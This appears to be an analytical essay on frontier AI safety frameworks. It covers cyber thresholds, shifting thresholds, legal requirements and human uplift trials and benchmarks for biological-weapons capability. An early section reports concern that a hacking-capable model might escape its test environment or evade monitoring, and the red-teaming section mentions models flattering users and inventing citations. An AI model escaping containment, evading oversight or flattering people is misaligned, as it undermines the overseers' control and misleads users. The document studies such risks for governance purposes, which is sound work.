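Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. According to Williams and Freund, cyber operations were never a formal category in the policy. Earlier versions listed them as a capability under "active assessment", but version 3.0 removed that listing without explanation.

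One possible argument for leaving cyber out is that most cyberattacks, even very expensive ones, are far less severe than what Anthropic calls "catastrophic risk." Anthropic reserves that term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and says it does not intend the policy to cover every risk it considers important. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and victims can fix those flaws and restore their systems. Google DeepMind relies on this kind of recovery when it argues that models past its cyber threshold do not need the very highest levels of security.

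OpenAI takes the opposite view. It argues that if a model could find and exploit flaws in all software, a single actor might cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems. OpenAI also worries that a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might escape its test environment or evade monitoring, leaving the company unable to track any of the other risks. A High rating in cyber therefore also requires OpenAI to protect itself against a misaligned model before using it widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post on the 2025 text, notes that no other category triggers such safeguards and describes the cyber thresholds as especially worrying.

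OpenAI's argument about its own defences is the stronger of the two, and the break-in at Hugging Face made it more concrete. A cyber capability belongs on the list if it can disable the measures that prevent a catastrophe, even if it doesn't cause one directly. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers part of this danger, but not a criminal who uses the model to attack a power grid. Anthropic puts strong cyber safeguards on Fable, but it has not published a threshold that would oblige it to keep them.

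### Who has to prove what

A threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose evaluators finish their tests and estimate a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. A developer that acts only on proof of danger, say a probability above 90%, would treat the model as below the threshold, while one that demands proof of safety, say a probability under 5%, would treat it as above. These numbers are invented, but the two standards do differ widely, and the evidence on models' biological capabilities now falls between them.

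Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

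In these cases Anthropic has chosen caution and added the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they had reached it. Some of the company's tests, like the proxy tasks in an inability argument, can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its 2026 model Astra was at the Critical level for cyber. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level.

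If a threshold requires proof of danger, a developer can stay below it by running few tests or weak ones. A "cannot rule out" standard removes that advantage because missing evidence counts against the developer, which then has a reason to pay for better testing.

Caution can also do more than inconvenience users of a model that might have been harmless: it can make it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies, but being unable to rule out danger turned out to be a weak argument.

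Google DeepMind's framework does not specify how sure assessors must be that a model has not reached a biology or cyber capability level. If an assessment "indicates" that the model has reached none of these levels, Google DeepMind relies on the inability argument and considers the risk acceptable.

### From fixed tests to risk reports

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. The original idea was the if-then commitment. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. This approach was attractive because a company could agree to expensive measures before it knew whether it would need them.

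The 2023 policy also fixed much of the testing in advance. The company's board approved the evaluations beforehand, and the policy specified how often to test, how much computing power to use for elicitation, and a sixfold scaling buffer between a tested model and the danger level. An outsider could, in principle, check whether the company had followed the rules.

The rules soon changed. After a year, Anthropic reported several small lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict one with confidence.

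In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. According to the changelog in its policy, fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change was an improvement because the company now had to argue for safety instead of waiting for a test to show danger, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

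In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed that commitment by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It does promise a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers, safeguards, remaining risk and reasons for going ahead.

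Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong public case, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not put some of the strongest protections in place alone. The company argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers continued.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to agree with much of it. They think that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and an earlier footnote had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides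 what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

### Thresholds that move

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The one reason it gave in its policy's changelog was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

In March 2025, Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current novel-weapons threshold depends instead on whether a model can stand in for a scarce specialist. This is easier to picture, and it names the obstacle that the company believes holds attackers back. It may also be harder to reach, because a model that halved the time a state programme needed, but could not replace the specialist, would seem to fall below it. The one-sentence explanation of the change does not make clear whether Anthropic intended this or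 which existing models are affected.

Critics suspect that companies move thresholds when their models get close to them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because under its old policy this would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. The clearest example concerns AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the higher one.

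OpenAI's timing raises a similar question. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. It announced the coming revision on August 18, 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level.

The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove bad faith. A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes near it, which is also when changing the threshold looks worst. Anthropic says its preset levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and it had always described the policy as a living document. It also kept its existing biology safeguards when it rewrote the policy. Still, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. Sceptics outside the company can judge a change only by the published reasons,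 so a one-line explanation is not enough.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic notes that California's law, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage the gravest risks. The European code also covers how developers protect their models from theft and attack. According to Williams and Freund, California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code calls for similar safety and security reports.

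Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy these rules. OpenAI's version covers harmful manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, which its main framework does not track closely. It also uses a much lower bar for harm, close to the one in California's law. But its upper two tiers for biology repeat the main framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word, and OpenAI designed those levels for harms that kill thousands. A model could therefore remain in the lowest tier, which includes minor help to experts, and still contribute to an attack that would qualify as a catastrophe under that law.

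## Uplift in biology: comparing people with and without a model

Most biology thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it has crossed one. Evaluators therefore also run trials comparing people who have the model with a control group that does not. The design also works outside biology. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without.

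### Difference, ratio and control group

Uplift can mean either of two numbers. If W is a group's average result with the model and N is the control group's average without it, then:

Difference = W − N

Ratio = W / N

Suppose one model raises a success rate from 1% to 4%, and another raises it from 20% to 80%. Both multiply the rate by 4. But if a thousand people attempt the task, the first model adds 30 successes and the second adds 600, so the difference between the rates is a better guide than the ratio to how many more attacks would succeed. The ratio is useful if it carries over from an easy trial to a harder real task, where the success rates would not, and it might, but this isn't guaranteed.

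A large ratio can also hide a low level of skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. According to *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a critical blog post, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, a difference of 12 percentage points. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, while the published ratio comes from a statistical model. The criticism is fair, but the tasks were hard for everyone. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

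The choice of control group can matter more than the choice of formula. If people score 20% on a task with the internet alone, 50% with an already public model, and 55% with a new model, the new model's ratio is 2.75 against the internet but only 1.1 against the public model. A developer needs the first comparison to learn how much danger AI creates as a whole, and the second to learn how much its own release adds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses both kinds of risk, absolute and marginal.

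Anthropic has generally used an internet-only control group in its trials. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies this choice by saying that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. However, this control group is becoming artificial because search engines now show AI-written answers, which researchers have to block.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a dangerous biological task with either Reflection's own model, Beam, or another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection gave the control group Kimi because it was interested in marginal risk. The result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. If that person had scored zero, the ratio of the Beam group's score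 to the Kimi group's would have been more than six times as high.

### Anthropic's planning trial

The same fragility affects a trial that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

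The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet and 2.53 for Opus. It had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus's ratio was below 2.8, but so close to it that Anthropic could not rule out needing stronger safeguards, and it applied them.

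This trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans from the group with the model would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative upper threshold. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 75.

The margins on the scores are wide enough to put the ratio on either side of the lower line:

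| Which score varies within its margin | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 group only (50% to 76%) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Control group only (12% to 38%) | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Both | 1.3 | 6.3 |

The last row is an extreme case, since both averages would have to be off by the full margin in opposite directions. How seriously to take the rows depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic's system card does not define. It may be a 95% margin of error on each average, or a standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants' scores varied. If it is a standard deviation, the averages are more certain than the table suggests, because individual variation partly evens out across a group. A rough calculation with nine people in each group then gives a 95% range of about 1.7 to 3.7 for the ratio, which still includes 2.8.

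On either reading, Opus almost certainly helped, because a gap of 38 points is hard to attribute to chance. But the trial was too small to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8. If one of the nine control participants had scored 23 points lower, the reported ratio would have risen above 2.8.

The scores also make the plans look better than they were. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% is very different from a 63% chance of success. But the plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of these failures, and a determined person might find and correct some of them. Counting only plans without critical failures as successes would therefore be too reassuring, since both groups would score zero and the trial would show no uplift.

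### The trials of early 2024

The first controlled trials had found much less. In January 2024 RAND published a study in which small teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human trials from 2023 to 2026, reports a sample of 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for the RAND study. If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. RAND's teams used models with their ordinary safeguards, and refusals hindered them.

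OpenAI published its own trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 in addition to the internet. The experts got a research version that was less likely to refuse. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

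The larger gain for experts, if real, would fit with *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices would miss the people models help most.

Anthropic ran a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024 and also found no significant uplift. All three results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and the trials were small enough to miss a real effect. Anthropic presents its Claude 4 trials as an important update to the earlier research. Better models are the obvious explanation for the change, but RAND's teams also faced refusals, so comparing the two studies does not show how much of the change came from better models.

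### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of these trials graded written work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help people do the laboratory work itself. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum among others. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

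The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together modelled the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a goal for each task but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous content. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

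That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models making success much rarer or more than twice as common.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes, which makes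 it more likely that one of them looks significant by chance.

They also broke the work into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall results as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

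The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Only nine people finished, so the power was much lower. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, to a rate of about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

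Both groups of novices did much worse than forecasters and experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% for novices without models and 27% for novices with them. A researcher at METR (2026) who helped run the trial writes that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable, because the trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

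### What the result leaves open

It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial alone, according to METR.

A reanalysis also suggests that bad advice from the models held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The first step was to choose the right materials from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 then used a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method.

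That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had used a workable approach. The 29 may have been more able, though, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

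The novices may also have underused the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. An uplift trial measures a model and its user together, but an inability argument depends on what the model can do when someone skilled tries hard. However, the participants who used the models most were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

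Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. METR's researcher concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

METR's researcher proposes repeating large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests that developers run before each release are accurate. The laboratory trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which is comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, so it does not work for a model whose weights are already public.

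### Trials of newer models

In newer trials, models help more with written work. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its refusals removed. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

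The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. The average was 5.6 in an earlier trial of the older Opus 4.5, although its participants could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. Averages from groups of about ten people are noisy, which may explain why Opus 4.6 had a worse average than the older model.

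No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. This threshold is more useful than a ratio of 2.8 because it measures how close the work is to succeeding and does not depend on the control group's score. It still applies only to a written protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out. Reflection says that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

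### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether a good protocol is enough depends largely on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is the main barrier to making a biological weapon, a chatbot that can explain everything in the textbooks may add little danger. The experts Anthropic surveyed for its work on Opus 4 generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought that others exaggerate how much of a barrier it is.

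In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. By their account, basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. They consider expert judgement a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which many students learn every year.

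The number of students is weak evidence, because students have teachers. The laboratory trials are closer to the situation of someone working alone, and they only partly support Jia and colleagues. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and fairly basic laboratory tasks. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of their internet-only group also learned to do it. So novices do seem able to learn the easier hands-on skills, with or without AI.

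Other results from the trial by Hong and colleagues suggest that inexperience is more than a minor obstacle, since about 94% of the participants did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis attributes part of the failure to the models' advice rather than the novices' lab skills. But 17 of the 29 people who had chosen a workable approach still failed.

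Future models may also supply some of the judgement that novices lack, and Anthropic lists access to otherwise tacit knowledge among its reasons for concern. Mythos Preview did not supply this judgement reliably. In a second exercise, which had no control group, ten biologists with doctorates used it to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases the model added detail to a user's unworkable idea without identifying its flaws.

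## Tests that stand in for biological weapons work

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because such weapons are illegal and a successful test would create the danger it was meant to measure. They use proxy tasks instead, as they do for cyberattacks. Proxies are harder to use in biology because a weapons project takes months and much of the work is physical, so each proxy covers only a small part of the project.

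Several proxies need no control group: exam questions, computer tasks for agents, design exercises on harmless organisms, and red-teaming by experts. Anthropic used all of them in its February 2026 Risk Report, which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

| Test | What it asks for | Claude's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers to multiple-choice questions on virology, with images | 48.3% | 22.1% for human experts |
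| LAB-Bench, four parts | Reading figures, understanding protocols and working with DNA sequences | Above the human baseline on all four | People's scores on the same parts |
| Long virology tasks | Planning a long biological project as an agent | 0.89 and 0.91 | Anthropic's warning line of 0.80 |
| Short computational biology tasks | Analysis with specialist software and databases | Above the lower threshold on all six tasks and the upper one on three | Anthropic's two thresholds |
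| Bioinformatics | Answering biological questions from raw genetic data | 0.732 | 0.623 for human experts |
| BioMysteryBench | Solving difficult analytical puzzles | 0.615 | 0.573 for people |
| Creative biology | Inventive engineering of harmless organisms | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with doctorates |
| Expert red-teaming | Help with ideas for new threats | Fast and broad, but not reliably original | The experts' own judgement |

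If Anthropic had not run a test on Opus 4.6, or another Claude model had scored higher, it used the best result from its other models. For example, the 0.89 came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the bioinformatics score from Claude Opus 4.5. Using the best results suits an inability argument, which needs an upper limit on what the models can do, but no single model produced all of these results.

Claude's lead over people varies a lot between tests. Its score was about four times the human baseline on creative biology and twice the baseline on virology questions, but only 17% higher on bioinformatics and 7% higher on BioMysteryBench. The lead seems to shrink as the tasks get closer to ordinary research, but this is weak evidence because the baselines come from different groups of people.

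### Exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, measures specialist knowledge. Experts answer fewer than a quarter of its questions correctly, and Opus 4.6 answered fewer than half correctly. Doubling the experts' score on such hard questions doesn't make the model twice as good a virologist. Anthropic now reports the score mainly to follow the trend, because all of its models exceed the human baseline. Other companies' models do too. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it beat every expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

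LAB-Bench was more useful for telling models apart. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with lighter safeguards, still scored below the human baseline on all four parts, and far below it at reading figures.

An exam question leaves out most laboratory work, because someone has already chosen the problem and made sure that it has an answer. OpenAI points out in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that real laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may miss. In November 2026 the company introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data instead.

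### Computer tasks for agents

Anthropic's long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio and two other firms, test whether a model can design a complex project from beginning to end. The tasks have no published human baseline, only a threshold of 0.80 set by Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the first task, although the older and generally weaker Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89. A score a few hundredths above or below the threshold therefore means little.

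For the February scores, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on one task and used a five-attempt measure on the other. Counting several attempts makes sense for finding the limit of a model's ability. But a user without expertise might not know which of the five plans was the good one, so the score exaggerates how much help that user would get.

Anthropic dropped the short computational tasks in April 2026, citing concerns about how it had specified and scored them. By then it had a better test, a problem that Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers gene therapies with AI, had given to 57 leading specialists since 2018. Participants predict how biological sequences will function and then design better ones. The data are unpublished, so no model could have memorised the answers. People had two to three hours, and models had about two. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude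 Mythos Preview, the model's average score was above the 90th percentile of human scores for prediction and in the top quarter for design, but it did not beat the best person on either.

This is the most convincing human baseline of the group, because people and models did the same job under similar limits and Dyno graded both the same way. However, it covers only design on a computer. Anthropic calls the skill a necessary but insufficient part of designing something new, and does not know what the result implies for longer projects.

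### Creative design on harmless organisms

A model that can invent is more worrying than one that can only repeat published work. Evaluators cannot ask for an original weapon, so in its creative biology questions SecureBio asks for original engineering of harmless organisms. In the February table, Claude scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates.

This test is also one of the least informative. Anthropic labelled it a weak signal because it was unclear what score would correspond to a dangerous ability. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the test with expert red-teaming and said that the test and the short computational tasks had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments. Nobody had shown that a model's score on an automated test of inventiveness with harmless organisms predicts its inventiveness with dangerous ones.

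### Expert red-teaming

For the February report, specialists spent two days discussing ideas for new biological threats with the model. They generally found that it made their research faster and broader by summarising papers and quickly producing many ideas, but that it could not consistently offer insights beyond the published literature. They also noted flattery, overconfidence, invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing.

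By April, more than a dozen experts had graded Mythos Preview for Anthropic on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 is comparable to a junior specialist, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. The median grade was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

For these grades, the experts compare the model with colleagues they remember or imagine, not with people who did the same task. The experts can also correct the model's mistakes, which a novice could not. Several of them independently said that the model was most helpful on topics the user knew least about, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field, in which case the experts overrated the model on topics where they could not check it.

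### The newest models

Mythos Preview scored a little higher than Opus 4.6 on the tests for known weapons. It got 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, up from 48.3%, and 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks, up from 0.79 and 0.91.

Anthropic has since become less confident in its verdicts. It treated its next Mythos model, Mythos 5, as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, and called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September 2026, it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, the second "with some uncertainty". In November, it also placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with that verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

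OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform its High threshold from those for Critical, and lists others as informational. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out several exploratory tests that try to measure parts of research that exams miss:

- Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot look up the answers. With so few items, a single lucky guess would change the share of correct predictions by about five percentage points.
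- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to develop new methods for prediction problems in biology. It grades accuracy and novelty separately, so a strange method that fails and a familiar one that works each lose marks.
- In a simulation by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms without human help. The simulated laboratory is advanced and well equipped, unlike one that a lone attacker would have. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

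OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger model in the release, struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. Anthropic's red-teamers had found the same, but this is weak evidence that the model can't do it. There were only two experts, and OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an unskilled attacker might. Showing that a model can't do something requires testers who try as hard as they can to make it succeed.

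An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), similarly describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in biology.

### How a mixed table becomes one judgement

No formula combines these results. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview is an example of this process.

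For known weapons, the model exceeded Anthropic's cutoff on the virology questions and on both long tasks, and the red-teamers' median grade was just high enough to count as a meaningful signal. Anthropic still found it hard to be confident that the model had crossed the threshold. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway and concluded that the remaining risk was "very low but not negligible". OpenAI had made a similar choice in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent* system card announced High safeguards for biology without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

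Once a developer has made that choice, its risk estimate depends more on the safeguards than on the test scores, so the estimate can be wrong even if every test was accurate. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this lapse in its August Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict.

The high scores mattered less for new weapons. Anthropic would have taken it as a warning if at least a third of the red-teamers, and no fewer than three, had given the top grade, but none did. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and telling good hypotheses from bad ones. This is a legitimate way to read mixed results, because a model's lack of one necessary ability is enough to argue that it can't do the task, however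 much it knows.

But a human can supply the judgement the model lacks. In Anthropic's exercise, experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so a team with an expert might need only the model's speed and breadth. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much Mythos Preview might speed up people who already had the expertise. It later wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below the threshold.

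The wording of the threshold explains how both statements can be true. Until May 2026, a model met the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. In its April card, Anthropic wrote that on a very literal reading many models already did this, simply by making people more productive. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. This is a fair point about general productivity, but it is harder to apply to Mythos 5, because Anthropic's description of that model comes very close to the wording it had just replaced.

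### From a score to a risk

Even with perfect scores, evaluators would not know how likely an attack is. Anthropic says it is hard to estimate from its results how much Claude would help an attacker with a complex project lasting months. It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests use proxies for the dangerous tasks. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts also said that biological data are uncertain and vary with place and environment, which makes it hard to set a credible baseline.

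Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attempts the translation for one narrow case, in which a single person or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model combines six estimates:

1. how many people there are at each level of training;
2. what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
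3. how many the authorities or other obstacles would stop;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people would then die.

Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI lets another 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The comparison assumes no new safeguards. The brackets give 90% ranges.

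| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the annual risk rises only sevenfold because Righetti estimates that the newly capable, who mostly have less training, are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. The extra 12,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage, which Righetti considers enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

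Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model, so their estimates are not fully independent of it.

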